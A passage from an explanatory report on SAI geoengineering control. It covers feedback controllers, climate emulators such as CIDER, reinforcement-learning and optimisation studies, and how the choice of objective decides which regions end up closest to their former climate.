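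The team continued the runs to 2500 to measure how much each controller had changed natural variability, and in all four cases the result was close to the prediction. This is good evidence that two equations are enough to choose the gains for a single global target, but weaker evidence about the real climate, because the equations were fitted to HadCM3L.

In a 2014 conference paper, MacMartin and colleagues measured the danger by the phase margin, the extra lag that would make a feedback loop oscillate indefinitely (in degrees, where 360° is a full cycle). With the same gains, the margin was 53° for decisions every year but only 26° for decisions every two years.

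### If the aerosol is twice as strong as expected

If a tonne of sulfur dioxide cools the planet twice as much as the designers thought, a fixed schedule would produce twice the intended cooling. With feedback, only the product GK matters, so doubling the climate's response has the same effect as doubling both gains. An operator who meant to use the low gains would in effect be using the high ones. The controller would reach the target faster but amplify natural variability more.

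The final temperature would be the same, because the controller adds up past errors and would keep adjusting the injections until the temperature met the target, here with half the injections the designers expected. If the aerosol were half as strong as expected, the controller would respond more slowly and end up injecting twice as much. Errors of this size are plausible, since the eventual warming from a quadrupling of carbon dioxide differed by more than a factor of two among the 24 climate models compared in the conference paper.

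This tolerance ends when the gains are already so high that doubling them makes the loop unstable. As an illustration, we can calculate that point by putting the 2013 paper's constants and high gains into its equations, though the paper does not report the result. With yearly decisions, the climate could respond roughly four times as strongly as expected before the swings grew without limit, compared with only about twice as strongly with decisions every two years. Low gains double both figures, so a cautious controller tolerates more error as well as producing less amplification.

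Feedback also fails where nobody knows which way more aerosol moves the target, as with rainfall in some regions. (A later section deals with other ways in which the model behind a controller can be wrong.)

### Aerosols and El Niño

In the HadCM3L test, the simulated sun dimmed as soon as the controller required it, but an aerosol layer takes time to build up or thin out, so the response times in the table are probably too short for SAI. MacMartin and Kravitz describe the step from injection rate to optical depth as a lag with a time constant of about one year. For an eight-year cycle, this lag delays the response by about 38°, nearly as much as the 45° that waiting a full year would cause.

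The controllers in recent SAI simulations respond to natural variability. In *Quantifying the Impact of Internal Variability on the CESM2 Control Algorithm*, Connolly, Prewett and colleagues (2024) ran the controller from the ARISE-SAI simulations outside the climate model and gave it maps of surface temperature with known natural patterns added. For the smoothed climate of 2035, when injections begin, the controller set a total of 0.43 Tg of sulfur dioxide a year. Adding a moderate El Niño and a common North Atlantic pressure pattern raised the total to 0.71 Tg, an increase of 65%. In the warmer climate of 2045, the same patterns raised it from 1.44 to 1.56 Tg, or about 8%.

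These figures exaggerate what would happen in practice, because the isolated controller had no record of earlier errors and was not acting on a climate that SAI had already cooled. But they suggest that natural variability matters most at the start, when the injections are small. Connolly and colleagues cite an earlier study that attributes 70% of the year-to-year variation in injections in the full ARISE-SAI simulations to El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. An El Niño usually fades within about a year, so much of the extra cooling would arrive after it had ended.

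### Measuring the aerosol directly

A controller can respond faster by regulating the aerosol layer's optical depth, which reacts to a change in injections within about a year, sooner than temperature does. Instruments can also measure optical depth with little noise. MacMartin and Kravitz therefore suggest two nested loops. A fast inner loop would adjust the injections to keep optical depth at a target, and an outer loop would revise that target according to the climate, more slowly because the ocean takes time to respond. Much of the uncertainty about SAI lies in how droplets form and grow, so the inner loop could correct many errors before they affected the surface. Reflective plans to develop a similar algorithm that would use observed optical depth and droplet size.

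Stardust, the company developing reflective particles, wants a faster response than this. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026) sets out the company's requirements for any SAI system, including the ability to make large changes to the forcing within a month. The limit is a month because the atmosphere's fastest responses to a change in forcing take weeks. The paper also calls for the forcing to fall to about 37% of its initial value within roughly a year after injections stop. At that rate, the layer would lose only about 8% in the first month, so an operator could thicken it quickly but would have to wait for it to thin. Being able to change the forcing within a month also wouldn't help the operator judge whether the last warm month was noise.

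### What this means for human decisions

Time spent deliberating delays the controller's response. A council that needs two years to agree on new injection rates has to make gentler corrections than one that decides every year, or it risks the swings seen in HadCM3L. MacMartin and colleagues warn that a decision process slow enough to gain political legitimacy may be too slow for good feedback control.

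This report infers from the same numbers, though their source does not, that a computer's speed is not in itself a reason to remove people from the yearly decision. The useful timescale for correcting the global temperature is years, and a computer saves at most weeks. For an eight-year cycle, a month of discussion adds less than 4° of lag, compared with the phase margin of 53° for yearly decisions. A committee that met every January, applied the agreed rule and reported by February would perform almost as well as a program that did so in a millisecond. A later section covers other possible reasons to remove people, such as deadlock or political pressure to depart from the rule.

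A volcanic eruption is the main case in which waiting for the yearly decision would do harm. In *The Potential of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection to Reduce the Climatic Risks*, Quaglia, Visioni and colleagues (2024) simulated an eruption of 10 Tg of sulfur dioxide during a deployment of similar size. Suspending the injections immediately reduced the extra cooling, and suspending them only in the hemisphere of the eruption reduced the shift in tropical rain. For eruptions much larger than the deployment, changing the injections made little difference. People can make such changes within weeks if they have agreed on a plan beforehand.

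Other decisions have to wait for evidence, however fast the controller is. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (Petchetti and Visioni, 2026) trained a statistical classifier to identify which of five simulated injection strategies had produced a single year's climate. All five strategies aimed for the same global temperature and began injections in 2035. The classifier could reliably identify the strategy from 2043 with regional and global data on temperature, rainfall and sea ice, and from 2049 with only global data. Its highest accuracy was 87%, compared with 20% for guessing, but it never exceeded 60% with a single variable from a single region. It was also trained and tested on data from the same climate model. A government that wanted to know whether a different strategy would have been better for its region would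 probably have to wait longer.

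## Emulators and reinforcement learning

Engineers worked out the gains of the PI controllers in advance, using test runs and a rough model of how the climate responds. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program finds its own rule by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward that measures how good the outcome was, and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to higher rewards. For SAI, the action would be a set of injection rates, and the reward would depend on how close the climate stayed to its target. The program has to train on a simulated climate because it can't experiment on the real one.

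### Why trial and error needs a faster climate model

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold first proposed RL for SAI in *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019), and named computing time as the main obstacle. They planned to use HadCM3, an older climate model that runs up to a thousand times faster than many newer ones, but one simulated year still took about 15 hours on a single processor thread. At that speed, for example, a program that practised on a thousand ten-year deployments would need about 17 years of computing.

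Limited computing power constrains ordinary research too. Irvin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation*, note that even on the best supercomputers, scientists can run only a narrow set of scenarios a few times each. The 2017 controller needed only 42 short test runs because it had just a handful of constants to set. Searching through many possible strategies takes far more runs.

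An emulator makes the search practical because it reproduces the climate model's output without redoing the physics. Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues, in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured the speedup in a related problem, where programs learn emissions policies instead of injection rates. Replacing a simple climate simulator with an emulator made training more than 100 times faster, with a typical error in global mean temperature of about 0.0004°C. Emulating regional rainfall under a changing aerosol layer is much harder than emulating that simple simulator.

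### CIDER

CIDER is probably the most fully documented emulator for SAI. Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Climate Intervention Dynamical Emulator (CIDER) for scenario space exploration*. The user enters the path of greenhouse gases and other human influences on the climate, and the amount of sulfur dioxide injected over time at any of seven latitudes (the equator and 15°, 30° and 60° in each hemisphere). CIDER returns monthly maps of temperature, rainfall and evaporation, and an extension estimates Arctic sea ice in September. It runs on a laptop in a few seconds or less.

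The calculation starts with the aerosol. For each latitude, CIDER adds up what remains of all past injections:

AOD(t) = sum over past months j of g(j) × q(t − j)

g(t) = β × exp(−(α + γq) × t)

Here q is the injection rate and t is time in months. β sets how much optical depth a tonne produces, and α sets how quickly that optical depth fades. The term with γ makes the aerosol fade sooner when the injection rate is high, so doubling the injections less than doubles the optical depth.

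CIDER then uses the box-diffusion model from the previous section, without the thin surface layer, to convert optical depth and greenhouse forcing into changes in the global mean. Finally, it multiplies each global change by a fixed map, one for greenhouse gases and one for each injection latitude, and adds the eight scaled maps together. This last step, called pattern scaling, assumes that each map keeps its shape as the change grows and that the effects of different injections add together.

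To find the constants, Farley and colleagues used 35-year runs in which injection at a single latitude jumped from zero to 12 Tg a year. They averaged the last 20 years of each run to get the maps. They could not get γ from those runs because the injection rate stayed constant after the jump, so they took it from simulations in which injections grew to hold a temperature target. They fitted CIDER separately to two climate models, CESM2-WACCM6 and UKESM1.

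CIDER was then tested on deployments outside its training set. In one, a controller injected at four latitudes to hold the world at 1°C above preindustrial levels. CIDER's typical error was 0.075°C for global temperature and 0.01 mm a day for rainfall, both smaller than the climate model's natural year-to-year variation. It was less accurate further from the 12 Tg runs. It underestimated the cooling by 13% with a target of 1.5°C, which needs less aerosol, and overestimated it by 8% with a target of 0.5°C.

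A stranger scenario gave a harder test. Three parties inject without coordinating, each with its own aim. One starts first, at 60°N, to cool the Arctic. Another injects at the equator to lower the global mean temperature, and the last injects at 30°S to restore the balance between the hemispheres. In 2053 the equatorial party stops for good. The Arctic party brings back half of its former capacity a year later, and the two that remain gradually move to equal injections at 30°N and 30°S. (A later section covers what uncoordinated deployments could do to the climate.)

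Farley and colleagues fed the same injection rates to CIDER and to CESM2-WACCM6. CIDER closely followed CESM2-WACCM6's optical depth, global and Arctic temperatures, and global rainfall. It also reproduced the swings in the temperature difference between the hemispheres, but with a constant bias towards a warm north and a cool south, probably because it lacks the relevant ocean dynamics. The researchers judged this match from the plotted curves and gave no error figures for it. The test is good evidence that CIDER can handle new combinations and timings of injections. It provides little evidence about the real climate, because CIDER's constants came from the same model it was tested against.

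CIDER also has no separate response for each season and doesn't generate natural variability, though users can add variability from a long climate model run. Its maps come from simulations of sudden injections, which have an earlier effect than gradual ones on the Atlantic current that carries heat northwards, so it gets the North Atlantic wrong for gradual deployments. Farley and colleagues don't consider it a substitute for a climate model in detailed studies of impacts. They found that rescaling an existing simulation worked about as well when only the temperature target changed, so CIDER's advantage is with deployments that nobody has simulated.

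The UKESM1 version of CIDER predicted global temperatures accurately in the four-latitude test, but probably only because it overestimated the optical depth and underestimated the cooling per unit of optical depth. These errors might not cancel in another scenario. Farley and colleagues found them because they could inspect each part of CIDER separately. They warn that such errors would be harder to notice if the parts were replaced with machine learning, which tends to fit its training data too closely and whose results often can't be explained.

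### Emulators that learn from more data

Researchers are nonetheless building machine-learned emulators, partly because fixed maps can't represent everything a climate model does. Irvin and colleagues assembled ClimateSuite, a collection of more than 33,000 simulated years from ten climate models, including 39 SAI experiments. They describe it as the first such dataset to include climate interventions. Their emulator can produce a given month, year or decade directly. Many earlier emulators advance in short weather-like steps, so small errors accumulate and the computing time grows. One leading emulator of that kind takes nearly three hours to simulate ten years.

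Building an emulator that responds correctly to a changing forcing is still difficult. In *Emulating the Forced Response of Climate Models with Generative Machine Learning*, Clyne, Kaltenborn and colleagues (2026) report some success with emissions scenarios outside their emulator's training data, including one with more carbon dioxide than any it was trained on. They also note that other recent emulators can be extremely sensitive to conditions unlike their training data, a problem that a later section discusses.

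Reflective plans to use machine learning to link a model of droplet formation to a model of stratospheric winds, which would make simulations of the aerosol itself much faster. In *AI for Safe Climate Cooling*, Roesch, Bommer and colleagues (2026) propose using deep learning to assess the risks of solar geoengineering quickly.

### Exploring scenarios and choosing actions

Anyone with a web browser can try an emulator of SAI. Reflective's *About the Simulator* describes a public tool that combines a simple emulator of global temperature with pattern scaling. Reflective has also made a web version of CIDER. Farley and colleagues include two Reflective researchers.

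Users of the simulator pick an emissions scenario, a maximum global temperature and a starting date. The defaults are moderate emissions and 1.5°C above preindustrial levels. A map and a chart then show the climate with and without SAI for each decade up to 2100, and a box gives rough estimates of the sulfur dioxide, aircraft and money required. In this standard mode, the tool calculates the injections, assuming that a controller adjusts them at four latitudes. In a custom mode, users enter the injections for each latitude and decade themselves.

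Reflective presents the results as an illustration of trade-offs, not a forecast. The shaded uncertainty ranges come from three variants of the same climate model, so they don't cover disagreements between models and are probably too narrow.

Tools like this answer "what if" questions, whereas a controller chooses the next action:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | Emissions and injection rates | The resulting climate |
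| Reflective's simulator, standard mode | Emissions, temperature target and starting date | Injection rates, the resulting climate and rough costs |
| Reflective's simulator, custom mode | Emissions and injection rates | The resulting climate |
| PI controller | Observed climate and its target | The next year's injection rates |
| Policy trained by RL | Observed climate | The next injection rates or aerosol pattern |

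The standard mode comes closest to acting as a controller because it calculates injection rates, but the deployment is hypothetical and the mode receives no measurements. A mistake in it could mislead workshop participants or a minister, but it would not directly change how much aerosol goes into the stratosphere, as a controller's mistake would.

Researchers also use emulators to explore the politics of SAI. *Identifying stable and effective solar geoengineering coalitions*, by Andreoni, Chiani and colleagues, joined an SAI emulator to an economic model and examined more than 1,800 possible coalitions of countries. Reflective, by contrast, plans an algorithm that would use observations of the aerosol layer to choose actions. It intends to develop the algorithm with one climate model standing in for the real world.

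An emulator used for exploration can also train a controller if a program tries out thousands of strategies in it and keeps the best.

### From a proposal to a trained policy

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed a program that would choose, once a year, how much aerosol to put into each of 73 latitude bands. With ten possible amounts per band, there are 10^73 combinations, so they proposed splitting the problem using methods developed for teams of cooperating programs. The program would practise in a neural network fitted to 2,000 samples of output from the climate model HadCM3, and each practice deployment would last ten years. The researchers would then check its strategies in HadCM3 or other climate models.

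They suggested this reward for each year:

r = −max [αP × |ΔP| + αT × |ΔT|]

ΔP and ΔT are a grid cell's departures from its preindustrial rainfall and temperature, and αP and αT are weights. The maximum is taken over all grid cells, so the reward depends only on the cell where the weighted change is largest. A strategy that suited nearly everyone would still score badly if it disrupted the monsoon in one region. The paper contained early simulation results but no trained policy.

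*Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) cited it as an initial attempt and suggested that RL could help decide where and when to release aerosols. Agrawal and Schroder de Witt (2023) described a similar project in *Utilizing AI emulators to Model Stratospheric Aerosol Injections*. They were collecting data from HadCM3 to train an emulator, and planned to alternate between improving it and using it to learn strategies for various objectives. Their conference abstract gave no results.

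In December 2025, Quan, Koll and colleagues published a trained policy in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it directly in a climate model rather than an emulator, and simplified the model to reduce the computation needed. The model had a coarse grid of 32 by 64 cells and a "slab" ocean, a single layer of water that stores heat but has no currents.

Before that, they tested the method on 21 versions of a much simpler model, where they could calculate the best aerosol pattern exactly. The program found that pattern and remained stable in every version.

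In the main experiment, carbon dioxide suddenly doubles from 390 to 780 parts per million. Without SAI, the simulated world then warms by 2.67°C in 30 years. The policy is a neural network that receives maps of the changes in temperature and in the net amount of water each place gains or loses (rainfall minus evaporation). Every month it sets the aerosol concentration in seven latitude bands. A practice run, or episode, lasts 30 years, or 360 decisions. The model then returns to its starting point for the next episode.

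At first the policy's choices are random. The training method, called actor-critic, estimates how much reward to expect from the current state of the climate. When an aerosol pattern earns more reward than estimated, the program adjusts the network to make similar choices more likely.

### The reward

The policy's reward depends on two errors:

eT = ⟨|ΔT|⟩

eW = ⟨|Δ(P − E)|⟩

ΔT is the departure from the present-day temperature and Δ(P − E) is the departure from the present-day balance of rainfall and evaporation. Quan and colleagues averaged both around each circle of latitude and over the previous five years before taking absolute values. The angle brackets then average over all latitudes, with each counted according to its area. Because the errors have different units, the researchers divided each one by its value under doubled carbon dioxide without SAI:

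r = −√[(eT / eT without SAI)² + (eW / eW without SAI)²]

The total reward R is the sum of r over the 360 months. A perfect score would be zero.

If SAI reduced neither error, both fractions would be 1 and r would be −√2, or about −1.41 a month. If it cut both errors to a fifth, r would be about −0.28 a month and R would be about −102.

Unlike the 2019 reward, which depends on the worst-off place, this one depends on the average. It also doesn't reflect a drought in one country if a wetter climate elsewhere at the same latitude cancels it out. The next section discusses how to weigh regions against each other.

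A program that maximises its reward can raise it by damping the ordinary fluctuations that the present-day climate also has, which would make the climate unnaturally steady. The five-year average is used because it removes much of the benefit of doing this. Quan and colleagues found no large change in variability, but in the main task the policy scored slightly better than the present-day climate left to itself, which means that it still damped the fluctuations a little.

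Averaging also introduces a delay. The policy acts every month, but the data it uses are two and a half years old on average. A PI controller would need lower gains with such a delay.

### What the policy learned

R rose from −400 for the untrained policy to −99 after 34 episodes, or about 1,000 simulated years, and more training did not improve it. For comparison, Quan and colleagues tested constant, uniform aerosol layers, the best of which scored −124. If the temperature and water errors contributed equally, a score of −99 would mean that each was about 19% of its size without SAI, compared with about 24% for the best constant layer.

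The policy put extra aerosol near the equator and at high latitudes. This makes physical sense, because greenhouse warming is strongest near the poles and some of the largest changes in the water balance occur in the tropics. In an earlier study with the same climate model, extra aerosol near the poles improved temperature but worsened the water balance compared with a constant layer. The learned pattern improved both. It still left the tropics too cool and the poles too warm, which is possible because the reward doesn't depend on the direction of an error.

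When SAI started at the same moment as the doubling, the policy kept the total amount of aerosol nearly constant. Quan and colleagues also trained a policy that could begin only after the world had warmed by 1.5°C, about five years later. It started with nearly 45 milligrams of aerosol per square metre and reduced this to about 30 within ten years. A third policy, rewarded only for tropical temperatures, also began with a heavy dose. Quan and colleagues note that *Kicking the can down the road* (Brody and colleagues, 2024) had described the same effect of a late start.

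A simple energy balance explains it. Let T be the warming above the target, F the greenhouse forcing and A the sunlight that the aerosol reflects, both in watts per square metre:

C × dT/dt = F − A − bT

C is the heat capacity of the climate, and b is the extra heat the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. If SAI begins when the forcing does, A = F keeps T at zero. If it begins late, T is already positive, and with A = F it falls only as fast as the planet loses its stored heat to space. Suppose T starts at 1.5°C and C/b is five years. With A = F, about 0.55°C of warming remains after five years. With a layer thick enough to eventually cool the world to 1.5°C below the target, T reaches zero after about three and a half years, and the operator can then thin the layer until A = F.

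Quan and colleagues never gave the program this equation, so it must have learned the effect of the climate's heat capacity from experience. But the heavy start is optimal only for the reward they chose, which has no penalty for rapid cooling or using a lot of aerosol. They regard the result as a warning that an operator who starts late has a reason to inject heavily just when the technology is least tested. Reflective's simulator also displays a warning about late starts, because cooling faster than the world is now warming could harm some ecosystems.

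### Is learning better than a simple rule?

The study didn't test the policy against a PI controller, so it can't show how the two compare. Even a constant layer, which is a weak baseline, gained 276 of the 301 points that separate the untrained policy from the trained one. The main task suited a constant layer unusually well, though, because carbon dioxide jumped once and then stayed the same. A PI controller may also be able to do some of what the policy learned, since a rule that responds to the latest error will inject heavily when the initial error is large.

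The experiment also did not include the kind of surprise that justifies using feedback. The policy was trained and tested on the same carbon dioxide scenario in the same climate model. The 2017 PI controller had to correct for a badly wrong forecast, and nobody knows how well the learned policy would have handled one.

Its aerosols were also simplified. They appeared in the chosen band at the chosen concentration, and they neither moved with the wind nor grew. Real operators would control only the injection rate, and the layer would respond with a delay. Quan and colleagues capped the concentration to imitate the effect of droplet growth, but the cap can't reproduce the delay.

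The learned policy stayed stable in these tests, but RL doesn't guarantee that it would elsewhere. An engineer can calculate a PI controller's safety margins in advance, but a neural network doesn't come with such a calculation. The network is also hard to interpret. Anyone with the formulas can work out why the 2017 controller reduced injections at 30°N in a given year, whereas Quan and colleagues had to build a separate model to explain why their policy started with heavy injections. A government that suspected the controller of harming its rainfall would want an explanation, and the network's weights alone would not be an adequate one.

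The main argument for RL is that it could handle complicated objectives. According to Quan and colleagues, no linear feedback algorithm for SAI has controlled more than three climate objectives at once, and designing one takes a lot of manual work because every adjustment affects several targets. With RL, a designer could add rainfall over farmland or sea ice extent as another term in the reward. The program could also learn responses that aren't proportional to the error.

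This is plausible but untested, because the policy handled only two climate variables. Adding objectives also would not give the operator more ways to influence the climate. Farley and colleagues note that in CESM2-WACCM6, injections at seven latitudes already cover the range of possible responses. No algorithm can meet dozens of independent targets by adjusting seven injection rates. RL could find a good compromise, but the weights in the reward would determine who benefits.

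Computing time is less of a barrier than the 2019 proposal suggested. Quan and colleagues estimate that training in a state-of-the-art climate model would take about 3,000 simulated years, or at most about two months on 2,000 processors. A large research centre could do that once, but repeating it for many rewards, emissions scenarios and climate models would be much harder. Emulators would therefore still be useful, with a full climate model to check the results.

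### A faster search in 2026

*Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models* (Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay, 2026) cites only two RL studies in its review of earlier methods, the 2019 proposal and the work of Quan and colleagues. Its own method uses calculus instead of trial and error. A differentiable climate model can calculate how a small change in each setting would alter the result, and an optimiser uses those calculations to determine which way to adjust all the settings at once.

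But weather is chaotic, so these calculations become less reliable as the simulated period grows. Dubey and colleagues checked them against the results of changing one setting and rerunning the model. The correlation was 0.91 over 7 days, 0.87 over 14 and 0.49 over 28. They therefore optimised eight days at a time and joined the pieces into a two-year run.

They warmed the simulated ocean by 4°C everywhere and let the optimiser cool the sea surface in five latitude bands to restore temperatures on land. This removed about 92% of the warming on land. The experiment leaves out aerosols, the slow response of the ocean and the energy budget, so it is further from a real deployment than Quan and colleagues' experiment. But its better baselines help to identify where the benefit of optimisation comes from.

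One baseline used the same total cooling but set all five bands to the same strength. It reduced the squared temperature error by a factor of 20.8, compared with 27.4 for the optimised strategy. For rainfall, the factors were 6.9 and 9.8. Another baseline kept each band's optimised strength but held it constant over time. It did as well as the full strategy, to within the scatter between runs. The researchers could therefore measure a benefit from choosing where to apply the cooling, but none from varying it over time. They caution that the objective may be too insensitive to detect the benefit of seasonal changes.

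If the same holds for aerosols, which nobody has shown, machine learning might be more useful for designing a deployment than for steering it. Researchers could use it to search for a good pattern beforehand and leave the yearly corrections to a PI rule that others can inspect.

Dubey and colleagues' strategy also beat uniform cooling when they replayed it in two AI-based climate models, but the pattern would still depend on the model. For SAI itself, Brody, MacMartin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM*, found substantially different optimal strategies in two leading climate models.

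The outcome would also depend on the objective. When Dubey and colleagues told the optimiser to restore only the average temperature over land, it removed 93% of the warming, slightly more than before. But it concentrated its cooling at the equator, where excess rain gave way to a shortage of similar size. The shortage nearly disappeared when the objective also counted how temperature errors varied from place to place, even though neither objective included rainfall.

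## Choosing a target when regions want different climates

An aerosol layer can't return every region to its former temperature and rainfall at the same time, so whoever writes the controller's objective also decides which regions end up closest to their former climate. In 2016, Kravitz and colleagues listed four essential criteria for designing a strategy, the first of which was an explicit statement of the objectives.

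### Why the old climate can't come back everywhere

The climate model CESM2 divides the Earth's surface into 55,296 cells. Restoring the annual temperature and rainfall of each cell would mean meeting more than 110,000 targets. Neighbouring cells have similar climates, so many of these targets would move together, but operators still have far too few settings to meet them all. Brody, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Using optimization tools to explore stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, work with seven injection latitudes. They rely on an earlier estimate that there are only about six to eight usefully different ways to inject for a cooling of 1 to 1.5°C. Injecting at two points close together produces climates too similar to tell apart within a reasonable time. An operator also cannot shade one country and spare its neighbour to the east, because winds carry the droplets around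 the globe.

Rainfall adds a physical obstacle, which Ricke (2011) explains in *Characterizing Impacts and Implications of Proposals for Solar Radiation Management*. Warming increases global rainfall and cooling reduces it, but greenhouse gases and reflected sunlight also each reduce rainfall directly, whatever happens to the temperature. When an aerosol layer cancels the warming, the two temperature effects cancel but the direct effects add up, so a world with high carbon dioxide and its old temperature gets less rain than it used to.

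### The best pattern depends on the goal

Early studies added aerosol to a climate model and examined the effects. Ban-Weiss and Caldeira (2010), in *Geoengineering as an optimization problem*, started from the climate they wanted and calculated which aerosol pattern would come closest to it. They doubled carbon dioxide from 390 to 780 parts per million in a model with a simplified ocean, then ran it with five distributions of 10 million tonnes of sulfate. The combined effect of several patterns was close to the sum of their separate effects, with errors of about 4% for temperature and 16 to 19% for the water balance (rainfall minus evaporation). They could therefore calculate the best pattern for a given goal, which they then checked in the full model.

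They tried two goals, restoring temperature and restoring the water balance. For each, they compared the best uniform layer with the best layer whose thickness could vary smoothly between the equator and the poles. The table shows how much of the change from doubled carbon dioxide each layer removed. The percentages refer to the root-mean-square change in averages over land at each latitude.

| Goal | Aerosol layer | Temperature change removed | Water-balance change removed |
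|---|---|---|---|
| Restore temperature | Uniform | 90% | 67% |
| Restore temperature | Varies with latitude | 94% | 51% |
| Restore water balance | Uniform | 85% | 74% |
| Restore water balance | Varies with latitude | 87% | 74% |

Moving aerosol towards the poles offset four percentage points more of the temperature change but sixteen points less of the change in the water balance. Even the layers designed for water made some places worse off. Around 15° north, a latitude that crosses the Sahel, southern India and Central America, the water balance changed more with the aerosol than it had from doubled carbon dioxide alone. Averaging over each latitude also hid some of the damage. When Ban-Weiss and Caldeira compared individual land cells instead, the uniform layer designed for water removed only 64% of the change in the water balance.

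The study fixed the aerosol in place at a height of about 40 km, so its percentages are a poor guide to a real deployment. The conflict between the two goals has proved more reliable, because it follows from the different ways sunlight and carbon dioxide affect rain.

Conflict between regions can also grow over time. In *Regional climate response to solar-radiation management*, Ricke, Morgan and Allen (2010) simulated 54 scenarios for stabilising global temperature. They measured each region's departure from its late-twentieth-century climate in standard deviations of its normal year-to-year variation, reasoning that people adapt more easily to changes that are small by local standards.

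Ricke gives the summers of India and eastern China as an example. In the 2020s, most of the scenarios kept both regions within one standard deviation of their old climates, counting temperature and rainfall together. By the 2070s, the scenarios that kept one region within that range did not keep the other within it. Both regions ended up much further from their old climates without SAI than in any scenario with it, mainly because they became so much hotter. On these measures, the two governments would have reason to argue about how much SAI to use, but neither would have reason to prefer none.

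### Two regions and one setting

A small invented example shows what such an argument would be about. Suppose regions A and B have each warmed by 2°C and both want their old temperature back. One unit of injection cools A by 1°C and B by 2°C. After u units, the remaining errors are:

A's error = 2 − u

B's error = 2 − 2u

A would choose 2 units and B would choose 1. A common compromise is least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors after multiplying each by a weight:

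wA × (2 − u)² + wB × (2 − 2u)²

Setting the slope of this sum to zero gives the best amount:

u = (2wA + 4wB) / (wA + 4wB)

With equal weights, u is 6/5, or 1.2. If A counts three times as much as B, u is 10/7, or about 1.43. A different rule minimizes the larger of the two errors. That happens when A is as much too warm as B is too cold, so 2 − u = 2u − 2 and u is 4/3, or about 1.33.

| Rule | Units injected | A's error | B's error |
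|---|---|---|---|
| B decides | 1.00 | +1.00°C | 0 |
| Least squares, equal weights | 1.20 | +0.80°C | −0.40°C |
| Smallest worst error | 1.33 | +0.67°C | −0.67°C |
| Least squares, 3 to 1 for A | 1.43 | +0.57°C | −0.86°C |
| A decides | 2.00 | 0 | −2.00°C |

Between 1 and 2 units, any change that helps A hurts B. Equal weights favour B. They leave A with twice B's error because each unit moves B's temperature twice as far, which gives B's squared error more influence on the result. A could fairly ask for the rule that equalises the errors or, if it has three times as many people as B, for the 3 to 1 weights. B could reply that it did nothing to deserve being pushed below its old temperature.

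Each of the five amounts is correct for a different goal, and the temperatures alone aren't enough to choose among those goals. A PI controller could hold any of the five amounts equally well.

Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and David Keith extended this geometry to many regions. They treat the warming as an arrow with one coordinate per region, which in the example is (2, 2), and the cooling from injections as another arrow, here (1, 2). If both arrows lay along the same line, some amount of injection would cancel the warming everywhere. The angle φ between them measures the mismatch. If damage grows with the square of the error, the largest share of the damage that injection can remove is:

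1 − sin²φ

In the example, φ is about 18° and the share is 90%. The three researchers used the climate model from the India and China study and weighted regions by population. They found that SAI could remove 99% of the damage from temperature changes or 97% of the damage from rainfall changes, and concluded that regional inequality might be a smaller obstacle than people often assume.

These percentages refer to squared changes, so removing 97% still leaves a typical change about 17% as large as before. Each also comes from an amount of aerosol chosen for that variable, so a single deployment couldn't achieve both. Ricke also points out that a large error in one region can produce the same angle as small errors in all of them. The measure indicates how much damage remains in total but not where it is, which a government would also want to know.

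### Rain and sea ice as targets

The 2017 controller had three temperature targets and used them partly as stand-ins for rainfall and ice. Lee, MacMartin and colleagues (2020), in *Expanding the design space of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering to include precipitation-based objectives*, controlled rainfall and sea ice directly. They kept the same four injection latitudes and three aerosol patterns (ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2).

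For each climate measure, they estimated which mixtures of the patterns would restore its average for 2010–2030:

αℓ0 + βℓ1 + γℓ2 = δ

Here α, β and γ are the measure's responses to the three patterns, and δ is the change the aerosol must produce per degree of global warming. Each such equation is a flat surface on a three-dimensional graph. An operator can meet several targets together only if their surfaces cross at a point that the four injection latitudes can reach.

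Global temperature and global rainfall both depend mainly on ℓ0, the uniform layer. Restoring temperature takes an ℓ0 of about 0.15 per degree of warming, but restoring rainfall takes about 0.10, so no single deployment can restore both. The position of the tropical rain belt depends mainly on ℓ1, the shift between hemispheres, so one deployment can restore it along with either temperature or rainfall.

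Lee and colleagues then ran two new controllers in the full climate model from 2060 to 2095, under the same very high emissions as in the 2017 study. One was designed to restore global temperature, the rain belt and September Arctic sea ice. The other had the same targets, except that global rainfall replaced global temperature. In the table, 100% means a measure returned to its 2010–2030 average, and anything higher means the aerosol overcorrected it. An asterisk marks each controller's targets.

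| Measure | Temperature, rain belt and ice | Rainfall, rain belt and ice |
|---|---|---|
| Global mean temperature | 97%* | 71% |
| Global mean rainfall | 148% | Within 1% of target* |
| Position of tropical rain belt | 99%* | Within 5% of target* |
| September Arctic sea ice | 108%* | 81%* |
| Temperature contrast between hemispheres (T1) | 98% | 68% |
| Temperature contrast between equator and poles (T2) | 68% | 65% |

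Warming would have increased global rainfall. The first controller removed that increase and reduced rainfall below its original level by about half the same amount. The second kept rainfall at its original level but left 29% of the warming in place. It also fell short on sea ice, because injecting at the four latitudes couldn't put enough aerosol near the poles without adding too much elsewhere.

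The regional effects were harder to predict from the list of targets. Northern India became drier under the older temperature-only strategy but wetter under both new ones. The Amazon also became drier under the older strategy, and even drier under both new ones. The new strategies had fewer runs, so these regional results are less certain than the global ones. Still, changing the global targets altered rainfall in both regions, although neither controller targeted either region.

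Lee and colleagues chose not to combine the percentages into an overall score, because ranking the strategies would have required a subjective judgement about which goals matter most. Researchers can leave the strategies unranked, but someone who programs a controller has to make that judgement, because the program must specify which target to give up when it can't meet them all. Lee and colleagues' own controllers gave up the sea ice target first.

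### More latitudes, and how much they help

Adding injection latitudes relaxes some of these limits. Brody and colleagues used existing simulations to estimate the effects of injecting at the same seven latitudes as in CIDER, with injections at 60° only in spring. They combined seven simulated strategies and searched for the mixture that minimised this objective:

J = sum over variables i of wi × (sum over strategies k of xk × βki)²

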